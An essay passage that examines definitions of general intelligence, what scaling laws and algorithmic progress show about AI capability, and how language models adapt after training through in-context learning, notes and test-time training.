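Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, think human intelligence is too limited to be called general. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, they give the example of Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, who is bad at chess compared with ordinary computer programs. They argue that people seem general to themselves because they can't see their own blind spots.

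Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had objected that brains are general in the sense that they can learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. This is true, but few people use "general" to mean "able to do everything"; a general practitioner, for example, can't treat every disease.

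Goldfeder and colleagues also invoke the No Free Lunch theorem, which states that no learning method beats any other when performance is averaged equally over all possible problems. The theorem doesn't refute Legg and Hutter, who point out that they don't weight all environments equally. Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system with finite energy would have almost none for each of infinitely many tasks. But an agent doesn't need to divide its energy evenly when simple environments carry nearly all the weight.

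Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) is a proposed replacement for AGI. An SAI can adapt "to exceed humans at any task humans can do" and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. The proposal measures progress by how quickly a system acquires new skills. An SAI doesn't have to be good at everything at once, and its proponents expect different systems to handle protein folding and laundry. Still, "any task humans can do" is a very wide range, so the proposal relaxes the requirement to master many tasks at once more than the requirement for breadth.

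If B gets through its 10,000 examples in a minute while A takes an hour over ten, B learns faster in terms of time, even though it needs far more examples. Goldfeder and colleagues mention efficiency under realistic limits on resources, but they also approve of self-play and large-scale simulation, in which a system practises against itself or in an artificial world, often a huge number of times. SAI therefore doesn't clearly require learning from little experience, and more computing power could be one way to achieve SAI.

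They argue that definitions based on learning are easier to test, since a tester can measure how fast a system learns instead of running an endless list of benchmarks. But the tester still has to decide which skills the system should learn, and this is no easier for SAI than for a performance definition because SAI leaves open what makes a task useful.

### Five hard cases

The table applies the definitions to five cases. "Fixed list" is the simplest performance definition, based on how many tasks in a given set a system can do.

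| Case | Fixed list | Universal intelligence | Wang's definition | Chollet's measure | SAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table covering every listed task | Passes | Low, unless it also covers most simple environments | Not intelligent | Zero | Fails |
| Fast learner that knows nothing | Fails until taught | High | Intelligent | High | Passes if it can learn to beat people |
| Fixed weights with notes | Passes if the notes are allowed and good enough | High if it earns reward widely | Intelligent if it keeps adapting | High if it learns from little | Passes if it can learn to beat people |
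| Constant rewriter that never improves | Keeps its initial mark | Low if it starts unskilled | Depends on why it rewrites itself | Zero | Fails |
| H.M. | Loses marks where tasks need new memories | Lower than before his operation | Intelligent, but less adaptive | High for tasks he could learn in one sitting | Fails, like every other person |

A lookup table that stores the right answer to every question is the worst case for performance definitions, because it passes without working anything out. Chollet gives it a score of zero because its priors contain the whole solution, so it has no need to generalise. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) likewise denies that a large random table is intelligent merely because it contains many states, although a table of correct answers is a harder case than a random one.

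Legg and Hutter would call an even bigger table intelligent if it did well across a huge range of environments, regardless of how it worked. Such a table would need an entry for every possible history. Even for exchanges of twenty words from a vocabulary of a thousand, that is 10⁶⁰ entries, far more than the number of atoms in the Earth. So the objection shows that different mechanisms can in principle produce the same behaviour, but an engineer could use a table to do well only on a short list of tasks.

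The performance definitions seem more plausible when applied to the fast learner. It can't yet do anything, so nobody would hire it, and it would be strange to announce on the strength of it that machines can do what people do. But a few months of teaching could fix its ignorance, which isn't true of the table. The learner also can't start completely blank. Chollet takes the No Free Lunch theorem to show that learning from data requires assumptions about it, and he thinks people are born with some, such as that objects persist when out of sight.

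The model with notes can satisfy all the definitions. Chollet's formalism represents a learning system as a stored state plus a rule for updating it, and a file of notes can be part of that state. Wang's own system, NARS, is similar in that its rules of inference are mostly built in and it keeps what it learns in a memory that it can revise. Under these definitions, whether notes are good enough depends on how much they let a system learn, which has to be tested by experiment.

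Wang's definition differs from the others in how it classifies a program that constantly rewrites its own code. If the program makes changes at random, it isn't adapting. But if each change is a sensible response to experience, his 2019 definition counts the program as adaptive, even if the world keeps turning out differently from what that experience suggested and the program never gets better. His 2022 measure gives the same program an S′ of zero, the same score as a program that never changes. This is a good reason to give success a larger role, as the reply to Wang suggests.

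H.M. was Henry Molaison, an American whose surgeon removed parts of both his temporal lobes in 1953 to treat severe epilepsy. Afterwards he could hold a conversation and do well on intelligence tests, but he soon forgot new people and events. He could still learn some skills. Over several days he got better at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, though he didn't remember having done it before.

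His case shows that someone can be intelligent while forming almost no new lasting memories of facts or events, but not that an AGI could do without them. H.M. couldn't have held most jobs, and Hendrycks and colleagues could reasonably say that he lacked one of the abilities of a typical educated adult. He was also 27 when he had the operation, so he could draw on many years of ordinary learning. In this respect he resembled a pretrained language model, which has a large store of old knowledge but can use anything new only for a short time.

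### What the definitions require

The definitions by Wang, Chollet, and Goldfeder and colleagues all require some ability to learn unfamiliar tasks, and Legg and Hutter's does so in effect. Only Chollet's measure requires learning from little relevant experience and prior knowledge, which is the strict sense of adaptability. Legg and Hutter's measure rewards quick learning within an environment, Wang's definition doesn't specify how much experience a system may use, and Goldfeder and colleagues' SAI may allow a great deal.

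Of these definitions, Wang's most clearly requires learning to last, since he describes adaptation as never ending. Chollet's basic formula assumes the system is reset before each new task, although he notes that it could be extended to lifelong learning. Legg and Hutter let the agent use its whole history within one environment but don't require it to carry anything into the next. Goldfeder and colleagues don't specify how long a new skill has to last. A model that learned well within each conversation and then forgot everything could therefore do well on Chollet's measure but fail the memory tests of Hendrycks and colleagues, which are part of a definition based on performance.

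None of the four definitions requires self-modification as such. Legg and Hutter place no limits on an agent's inner workings, and Goldfeder and colleagues don't prescribe an architecture. Chollet's system has to update its state, but the rule for updating can stay fixed. Wang's definition is the furthest from requiring self-modification. He expects a system's skills to change much more than its way of learning, which he treats as roughly constant, and he thinks it is meaningless to say an AI improves its own intelligence until someone explains what the improvement would consist of.

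These accounts of intelligence therefore don't justify including self-modification in the definition of AGI. Someone who wants to include it would have to show that a system with a fixed way of learning could never learn well enough, which is a claim about how machines work rather than what a word means.

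## What scale buys and where the argument for it is disputed

The route claim concerns how machines work, and its second premise is that scale alone does not produce efficient learning. Defenders of scale often cite a short essay by Richard Sutton in support of their view.

### The Bitter Lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues from seventy years of AI research that general methods that use computation work best in the long run, because computation keeps getting cheaper. He argues that researchers like to build in their own knowledge of a problem, which helps at first, but progress then levels off and a simpler method with more computing power overtakes theirs. In 1997, a program relying on massive search beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go twenty years later.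 In speech recognition, statistical methods outperformed methods built on human knowledge of words and the vocal tract.

Sutton names two kinds of method that seem to keep improving as computation grows, search and learning. A chess program that looks ten moves ahead instead of five is doing more search, while one that plays itself a million times and adjusts to what won is learning. Sutton never mentions the number of parameters in a model, and he doesn't claim that size is enough. His essay gives no reason to scale up a method that stops improving when it gets more computation.

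"The Bitter Lesson" also supports the case for adaptability. Sutton wants agents "that can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered". A language model only partly fits this description. It learns by a general method and uses enormous computation, but mostly from text in which people wrote down what they had already discovered. Sutton's later praise for Gary Marcus's campaign on the limits of language models is therefore consistent with the essay.

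### Scaling laws

The Bitter Lesson is an argument from history and makes no numerical predictions. Scaling laws do. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

- L is the loss, the average penalty for predicting the next token (a word or word fragment).
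- N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in training.
- E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since nobody can be sure what comes after "my name is".
- A/N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters.
- B/D^β is the extra loss from training for a limited time on limited text.

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" estimates a model's loss as E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The fitted constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Chinchilla, the model built to test the paper's conclusions, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Seventy billion to the power 0.34 is about 4,870, so the parameter term is 406.4/4,870, or about 0.083. The data term, calculated the same way, is about 0.163. Adding both to 1.69 gives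 a predicted loss of about 1.94.

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so increasing both tenfold takes a hundred times the computation. The loss terms for parameters and data shrink to 0.038 and 0.086, and the total loss falls to about 1.81. The probability the model gives the correct next token, averaged geometrically, rises from about 14% to about 16%. A perfect predictor would reach about 18%.

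These constants weren't quite right. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points by reading the positions and colours of dots in a published graph. They then refitted the formula, getting E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2,085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding the constants for publication had made the errors worse. The table compares the two versions.

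| Parameters | Tokens | Training computation | Loss, 2022 constants | Loss, 2024 constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1 | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 700 billion | 1.4 trillion | 10 | 1.89 | 1.93 |
| 70 billion | 14 trillion | 10 | 1.86 | 1.93 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 100 | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 10,000 | 1.75 | 1.85 |

In both versions, more scale always helps, but each hundredfold increase in computation helps less than the one before. The bottom row is a long extrapolation, since the largest model in the original experiments had about 16 billion parameters. According to *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), the formula describes known results well but predicts less accurately the further it is extrapolated. The constants also depend on the text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the same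 formula to a different collection of web pages and got different values.

### Why loss is not ability

We can't tell from a fall of 0.12 in loss what new things a model can do. The loss is an average over every token, including many that don't affect whether an answer is right. Abilities also often depend on a chain of steps, so a modest improvement in prediction can turn a model that usually fails at a task into one that usually succeeds. If a model gets each step of a ten-step calculation right with probability 0.8, it finishes correctly about 11% of the time. If the probability per step rises to 0.95, it finishes correctly about 60% of the time.

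Small differences in loss can matter. Gopher, an earlier model, used about as much computation as Chinchilla, but had four times as many parameters and trained on only 300 billion tokens. The 2022 formula predicts a loss of 1.99 for Gopher, only 0.05 higher than Chinchilla's. But Hoffmann and colleagues found that Chinchilla did better on a large range of tests, and by more than 7% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

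A model with lower loss can also be less able. In an experiment for Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026), Patel and Han found that a model built to a newer recipe, NeoX, had a lower loss on the same held-out text than one built to GPT-2's recipe, but did worse on their benchmark at the largest budget they tried. They suspect noise in the benchmark, so this isn't strong evidence. But even a perfectly measured loss on ordinary text wouldn't show how fast a model learns an unfamiliar task, which is the ability premise 1 of the route claim is about.

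### Four things to scale

Developers can scale parameters, data, reinforcement learning, or the computation a model uses while it answers. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula covers only parameters and data.

An influential 2020 analysis recommended that anyone with ten times the computation make the model 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both equally, which works out at about 20 tokens per parameter. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is best only if the goal is the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. A company also has to pay for running the model. For a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 140 trillion tokens, their formula gives a loss of 1.82, almost as low as the 1.81 in the table for a model ten times larger trained with the same computation. Patel and Han report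 that frontier models train on up to a hundred times as much data as the 20-to-1 rule recommends, so more training computation does not necessarily mean a larger model.

Better data has probably mattered as much as more data. Patel and Han trained models on different combinations of public training recipes and public text collections, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025, and compared the computation needed to reach the same score on ten fairly easy tasks. The 2025 recipe was 3.7 times as efficient as the 2019 one, and the 2025 text was 12.0 times as efficient as the 2019 text. The 2019 text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 collection starts from a scrape of the whole internet, and a trained classifier picks out the useful parts. The scaling formula doesn't capture this improvement because D counts tokens regardless of their quality.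 But the experiments were tiny by commercial standards, and Patel and Han think careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have more capacity to absorb worse text.

This evidence includes no public equivalent of the Chinchilla formula for reinforcement learning, but one case is suggestive. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an industry analysis, reports that OpenAI used one pretrained model, GPT-4o, as the base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series. It concludes that for 18 months the company's gains came entirely from reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining. If that's right, OpenAI's models gained a great deal of ability without a change of base model. This is still an example of scaling, because OpenAI was using more and more computation for reinforcement learning.

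The effect of extra computation at the time of answering is easiest to see when a model gets several attempts. In SRE-Bench, a model has to work out what a program does without seeing its source code. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that Astra scored 88.0% with one attempt and 99.2% within four. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 55.9% to 68.7%, so it still scored lower with four attempts than Astra did with one. Someone also has to recognise which attempt succeeded. This is easy if a program can check the answer and hard if the task is to write a good novel.

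Longer reasoning is another way to use more computation on an answer. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the switch to models that reason at length was worth a tenfold increase in pretraining computation, though these models cost much more to run. The supply of this computation is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 finding that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6 times. But newer models don't always need more time to do better. On the computer-use test OSWorld 2.0, Astra beat Sol by about seven points while taking about 40 minutes per task, compared with Sol's 75.

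Nobody outside the company can say how much each of the four contributed to Astra. OpenAI credits "pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" and gives no breakdown.

### More computation or better ideas

Researchers have tried to divide past progress between computation and ideas by measuring how much less computation it takes each year to reach the same level of performance. The standard reference, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) by Anson Ho and colleagues, estimates that training methods became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. The computation used in training grew about ten-million-fold over roughly the same period, so on these figures ideas contributed a great deal, though less than computation.

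Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out where the factor of 22,000 came from. They removed well-known improvements from a small model one at a time and measured how much more computation it needed. Most improvements had reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Together, they reduced it by a factor of 7.9 compared with the LSTM, the kind of network that was standard before 2017. Even with a generous allowance for untested improvements, the total stayed below 100.

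Gundlach and colleagues think most of the missing efficiency appears only at large scale. To reach a fairly modest level of performance, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a transformer, the design behind today's language models. To reach a higher level, it needed 29 times as much. Extending the two curves to 2023 training budgets, they estimated that switching to transformers improved efficiency by a factor of 352. Replacing the 2020 advice about model size and data with the Chinchilla advice contributed a factor of 3.7, and all other changes together contributed 2.6. The combined gain is a factor of about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of it comes from the two changes whose value grows with scale.

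The extrapolation is a serious weakness, because their transformers had at most 29 million parameters and the curves extend about five orders of magnitude past the LSTM experiments. Epoch AI's newsletter *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which discusses an earlier version of the paper, calls this kind of extrapolation heroic but still gives the result considerable weight. Ho and colleagues had considered whether new methods improve the returns to scale, and judged the effect negligible. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) assumes there is no such effect, but only because the data needed to test for it were missing.

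If Gundlach and colleagues are even roughly right, scale and ideas produced the progress jointly, and it makes little sense to ask which one caused it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a simple model of an extreme case. Let T be training computation and A the quality of the algorithms, and let capability be min(A, T) × T. If A is 10 and T is 5, capability is 25. Doubling A to 20 changes nothing, because there isn't enough computation to use the better algorithms. Doubling T to 10 while A stays at 10 raises capability to 100. Someone who saw only the two results would credit computation with the whole gain, although the gain would have been much smaller with worse algorithms.

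Scale and ideas also depend on each other. Training very large models tends to break down, for example when the updates to the weights grow out of control, and Patel and Han think the main value of better model designs has been to make more computation usable. An idea that helps only at large scale is hard to discover without large experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also raises the possibility that researchers found methods suited to scale because they were already scaling up. With less hardware, they might have looked for different ones.

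In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. Epoch AI's newsletter gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the ability of an earlier model, BERT, using 3% of the training computation. This efficiency gain still depended on scale, because BERT had to be trained first.

So it isn't surprising that the estimates disagree. Patel and Han's small experiments give a 1.57-fold efficiency gain per year. Epoch AI's newsletter gives a best guess of about tenfold, with a plausible range of twofold to fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the gain at 16- to 60-fold, but its estimate is for matching a level that someone has already reached, which distillation makes much easier. For the frontier, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes progress mainly to computation, which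 grew nearly 5,000-fold in its data, while shared improvements in algorithms contributed a factor of 7.5. It also finds that some developers need up to 61 times as much computation as others to reach the same level, but that the know-how behind this difference matters most below the frontier, where it helps developers fit existing abilities into smaller, cheaper models.

I think the evidence supports the claim that progress at the frontier would have been far slower without scale, but not that older methods would have reached the same point with more hardware. By Gundlach and colleagues' figures, an LSTM with 2023's computing budget would have wasted more than 99% of it.

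### Running out of text

The oldest worry about scale is that data will run out. Suppose a developer keeps Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens and adds parameters without limit. With the formula's 2022 constants, the loss never falls below 1.85, whereas increasing both parameters and data tenfold would bring it to 1.81. With the 2024 constants, the limit is about 1.89, almost exactly the loss that the tenfold increase would give. How much a shortage of data would limit progress therefore depends on constants that two careful groups estimated quite differently.

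Better text has been such a large part of past progress that progress might also slow once developers have cleaned up the text they have. Patel and Han make this point because most of the collections they tested were selected from the same scrape of the web. The person who introduced Beren's *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* on a forum expects data to run out between 2028 and 2031.

Defenders of scale can reply that web text is no longer the only source of training data. Models can write new training text, although Patel and Han didn't test how well this works. In reinforcement learning, a model produces its own attempts, and the developer needs only tasks and a way to score them. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers a harder version of the objection, that automating every job would require millions of recorded examples of each,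 which might take decades to collect. The paper concludes that such bottlenecks would slow rapid progress but not stop it. The defenders' reply is most convincing for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. For work that takes months to succeed or fail, attempts are slow to score, so there could be a real shortage of data.

### Breadth without efficient learning

Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, raises another objection. He accepts that scale works but doubts that models have become much better at learning from few examples during training. He thinks developers have mostly broadened and improved the data instead. On this view, a model is good at tax law because its training contained a great deal of tax law, and learning a new subject would take as much data as ever.

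This is close to premise 2 of the route claim, and I find it plausible for learning that changes a model's weights. But a model can also learn a task from material in its input, and Astra's performance on unfamiliar ARC puzzles suggests that it can do this with very little practice. Perhaps slow, expensive training on a very broad range of material makes a model quick to learn whatever resembles something it knows. Similarly, a person who speaks six Romance languages will learn a seventh quickly, though the six would count as priors under François Chollet's measure. In The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, Chollet argues only against scaling pretraining and praises methods that adapt to a task while answering, so he doesn't necessarily reject other kinds of scale.

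Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, calls scale "triumphant" at covering many tasks but thinks it has contributed almost nothing to a system's ability to change its own structure. He points out that a transformer with 70 billion parameters remains a transformer even when a problem would suit a decision tree (a program that sorts cases through a series of simple questions). This is true of the network, but a model with a harness that lets it run code can write a decision tree, run it and use the result. Kriuk would need to show that some problems require the network itself to change its structure, and this example doesn't show that.

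### A missing idea

Other critics think a basic discovery is still missing. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs his own company, considers 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, with another age of research beginning in 2026. Gundlach and colleagues give him some support. If two changes account for most of the measured gains, the next large gain may also need a fundamentally new design, and nobody can plan when someone will find one. But Sutskever's periods are about where the next improvement will come from, and they don't imply that a new idea would work on a small computer. The transformer, for example, helps mainly on large ones.

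Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues, including the AI researcher Julian Togelius, are much more pessimistic. In *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change* (November 2026), they argue that no one has a precise roadmap to AGI because no one knows how to achieve it: "If they did, they would have done so already." Progress could depend on breakthroughs in cognitive science that nobody has made. They also ask why machines should be able to work out how to build something more intelligent than people when people can't.

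AGI may require a breakthrough that no one has made yet, and I don't see how anyone could rule that out. But the argument that anyone who knew how to build AGI would already have done so doesn't work, because a team might know a method that needs ten times more computation than it can afford this year. People have also built capable models without knowing in detail how they would work. Hoffmann and colleagues, for example, could estimate how well Chinchilla would predict text without knowing how it would do so. Uncertainty about whether current methods will lead to AGI is a poor reason to call the expectation that they will "baseless".

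Recent mathematics also bears on whether machines can find what people haven't. For more than a decade, the best result on close pairs of primes was that infinitely many pairs are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently reduced this to 240, and OpenAI reports that Astra then helped to reduce it to 186. Astra also improved a term, unchanged for over 80 years, in a bound on unusually large gaps between primes. It scored almost 15 points higher than Sol on the hardest tier of FrontierMath.

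These results make it very hard to argue that scaled-up models only repeat their training data. They are weaker evidence that no new idea is needed. Anyone can check a proof, so proofs suit both reinforcement learning and long search, but there is no comparable way to check a theory of how to build better minds. It's also unclear how much scale contributed, since OpenAI doesn't separate its effect from that of other factors. If anything, the results support the search and learning that Sutton favors, rather than size.

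### Who defends "scale alone"

Kriuk says nearly the whole AI industry believes that more scale will close the gap. But it's hard to find anyone who holds this view in the strict sense. Sutton defends general methods. Hoffmann and colleagues showed that a model could beat another four times its size, and stressed the need for larger, high-quality datasets. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* attributes most, but not all, progress at the frontier to computation. Greg Brockman comes closest when he says that text models will reach AGI, but his own company attributes Astra to years of research as well as large bets on training.

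This makes premise 2 easy to accept but not very useful. Anyone defending the route claim has to refute the view that today's methods will be enough if developers keep adding computation, better data and the usual improvements. That requires finding an ability that stays poor even when all of these increase together. Lasting learning is the obvious candidate, because neither more parameters nor longer thinking will by itself change a released model's weights.

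## How models adapt after training

A released language model can adapt to a new task without changing its weights, and every chatbot user already relies on this. Some newer methods also change the weights.

### Learning from the context window

OpenAI's GPT-3 made in-context learning widely known. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) gave the model each task with no examples, one example, or as many as fitted in its context window (usually 10 to 100), without changing its weights. On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, it answered 64.3% of questions correctly with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with more.

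*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) tested eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Larger models did better even without examples in the prompt, and adding examples usually helped them more. The survey *Small Language Models* (2024) found the same trend among much smaller models, but five examples improved their results by only 2.1% on average, and some of the smaller ones got worse.

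It isn't clear how much of this is learning. If a model has already read a lot of French, three English words with their French translations only show it which task to do. Brown and colleagues left open how often GPT-3 learned a new task rather than recognising one from its training. But it could use an invented word in a sentence after seeing a single definition, which is hard to explain by recognition alone.

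How can a network learn anything if its weights don't change? von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, found one possible answer. Gradient descent is the formal name for the way training nudges the weights to reduce the error. Suppose the context has two examples, in which 1 goes with 2 and 2 goes with 4, and the model has to say what goes with 3. Ordinary training could start with a weight *w* of zero and take one step to reduce half the average squared error. With a learning rate of 0.4 and two examples, that gives

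*w* = (0.4 ÷ 2) × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 2,

so the prediction for 3 is 6.

Attention, the part of a transformer that lets each token draw on information from the others, can reach the same answer without changing any weight. It compares a "query" with a series of "keys" and adds up the matching "values" in proportion. Here the query is 3, the keys are 1 and 2, and the values are 2 and 4. Multiplying the query by each key gives 3 and 6, and the weighted sum is

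0.2 × (3 × 2 + 6 × 4) = 6.

This is the same sum in a different order. Von Oswald and colleagues proved that a single simplified attention layer can always imitate one step of gradient descent on problems of this kind. They then trained small networks on random problems, and the networks learned much the same solution without having it built in.

The simplified layer leaves out softmax, which standard transformers use to turn comparisons into proportions. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their account to explain only a limited part of in-context learning. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) compared in-context learning with gradient descent in real language models and found that they behave differently. For example, the order of the examples doesn't affect a gradient step averaged over them, but it can affect a language model's answer.

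*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) shows, without relying on gradient descent, that running a transformer block with some context is mathematically equivalent to running it without the context after a small change to the weights of one of its layers. The context therefore acts like a weight update, but only while it is present.

### Notes, summaries and tools

The harness can make the effect last longer by saving text and putting it back into the model's input later. If there is too much to put back at once, the harness can search a database and retrieve only the entries that seem relevant. *Teaching AI to learn*, an early 2026 article on the AI news site Transformer, compares such a model to Leonard in the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and tattoos clues on himself.

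A long conversation can also outgrow the context window. The usual remedy is compaction, in which the model summarizes the conversation so far and continues from the summary. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) reports that after compaction, Claude Code, a programming agent, would often undo code improvements the two had worked out together, because the summary left out the reasons for them.

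Irrelevant notes can also distract a model. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, a 2026 essay that is optimistic about notes, reports that the model Kimi K2.5 tended to treat anything at the start of its context window as very important, and kept bringing up an irrelevant note that Claude ignored. The essay predicts that models will use their notes better as they become more intelligent. If so, even this simple form of memory depends partly on scale, because a model needs good judgement to decide what to write down and when to ignore it.

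A model can also save a procedure as a program. ARC Prize's (2025) analysis of that year's competition describes a system by E. Pang that solves visual puzzles by writing Python programs and builds up a library of reusable pieces. Such a system might write a function that finds the largest shape in a grid, then call it again whenever a puzzle needs it. A function preserves a method exactly, which a summary often doesn't, but saving a function, like writing a note, is not self-modification.

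### Training on the problem itself

Test-time training changes the weights, but only for one problem. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, tried it on the first version of the ARC puzzles. Each of these puzzles shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. For a puzzle with three pairs, A, B and C, the method works like this:

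1. Hide the second grid of C, and have the model predict it from A, B and the first grid of C. Doing the same with A and B gives three practice puzzles with known answers.
2. Rotate, flip and recolour the grids and shuffle the examples, to make up to 250 practice puzzles.
3. Attach a small set of extra weights to the model, known as a LoRA adapter, and train only those on the practice puzzles.
4. Solve rotated and flipped versions of the real puzzle, turn the answers back, and submit the two that come up most often.
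5. Use a fresh adapter for the next puzzle.

The procedure raised the score of a model with 8 billion parameters from 18.3% to 47.1% on the 400 public test puzzles. Another team's model reached 53.0% with the same procedure, and 61.9% when combined with a system that writes programs, about the same as the average person's 60.2%. The combined system scored 47.5% on a hidden set of puzzles. Akyürek and colleagues suspect that the hidden puzzles differed more from the system's training puzzles.

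The voting in step 4 also helped, so changing the weights doesn't account for all of the gain. The model had also practised beforehand on artificial puzzles of the same general kind. But the design of the training mattered. In tests on a smaller model, leaving out the rotations, flips and recolouring cut the number of solved puzzles by 55%. Training on each pair separately, instead of on practice puzzles with examples, cut it by 38%. The training worked best when it gave the model practice at in-context learning, so it's misleading to treat training and in-context learning as rivals.

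The method also helps on tasks that don't involve grids, though the gains are smaller. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 mostly verbal reasoning tasks, the model scored 50.5% with ten examples in the context and 57.8% after training on the same ten. Training greatly improved bracket matching but lowered the score on evaluating logical expressions from 85.7% to 80.4%. Akyürek and colleagues think the method may help more with picking up patterns than with calculating step by step.

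Later work applied the idea to unsolved problems. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) ran reinforcement learning on a single open problem, with 50 rounds of 512 attempts each. Ordinary reinforcement learning is designed to raise the average score, but a discovery needs only one excellent attempt. The researchers therefore weighted each attempt by e^(βR), where R is its score and β controls how strongly the training favours the best attempts. With β at 1, an attempt that scores 3 gets about seven times the weight of one that scores 1.

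An open model from OpenAI with roughly 120 billion parameters set new records on almost every problem tested, at about $500 each. Its program for one type of graphics processor ran in 1,161 microseconds, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry. It also improved the best known bound on a problem posed by Paul Erdős from 0.380924 to 0.380876. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) reduces the cost by training only a small model that suggests strategies, while a much larger model writes the solutions.

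These systems could check every attempt automatically, but most documents don't come with a score, so a model that trains while reading has to practise predicting the text. In *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?*, Saka (2026) took one training step after every 128 tokens of a book. Prediction loss fell by 5% to 8% in models with standard attention, and one of them did better with training and a short context window than with the whole 32,000-token text in context. The models had picked up the style and vocabulary, but not the contents. When Saka asked questions about parts of a document that were no longer in the window, the training recovered none of the lost accuracy.

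Saka used ordinary models that had not been prepared for this kind of updating. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (2026) uses "fast weights", a small part of the network that updates quickly as text comes in and stores associations between keys and values. According to Saka, models trained to use such weights do get better at retrieving information after tens of billions of tokens of extra training.

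Test-time training usually discards the new weights. Yuksekgonul and colleagues, for example, wanted the faster program, not the model that wrote it. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes attempts to keep more of what a model learns, including a "sleep" phase that moves experience from the context into long-term weights.

### Two obstacles to lasting learning

Continual learning means acquiring lasting knowledge and skills after release without losing old ones. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* describes it as learning without separate phases for training and use.

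The older obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training a network on something new destroys what it learned before. For example, a network might have two inputs and two weights, with the output *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂. Its first task is to output 2 when both inputs are 1, and training sets both weights to 1. Its second task is to output 3 when the inputs are 1 and 0. Because the second input is 0, *w*₂ has no effect on the error, so training changes only *w*₁, which rises to 3. The network now gets the second task right but outputs 4 on the first.

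The network had enough capacity for both tasks, since weights of 3 and −1 would have solved them. Training on the two tasks together would have found those weights. Forgetting happened because the new training data had no examples of the first task.

Saka found that training a language model on the text of new facts gave 30% recall in ordinary conversation, compared with 80% when the facts were in the context. The training also lowered the model's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, by 36 to 38 percentage points. On this evidence, a user who wants a model to know something is much better off putting it in the context.

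Loss of plasticity is the opposite problem, in which a network gradually becomes unable to learn anything new. Many networks contain units that add up their inputs and output zero if the total is negative. Suppose a unit receives an input between 0 and 1 and adds a trainable number *b*. If a long series of tasks pushes *b* down to −2, the total is always negative, so the unit always outputs zero. A small change to *b* doesn't affect the output, so the training rule leaves *b* unchanged and the unit keeps outputting zero.

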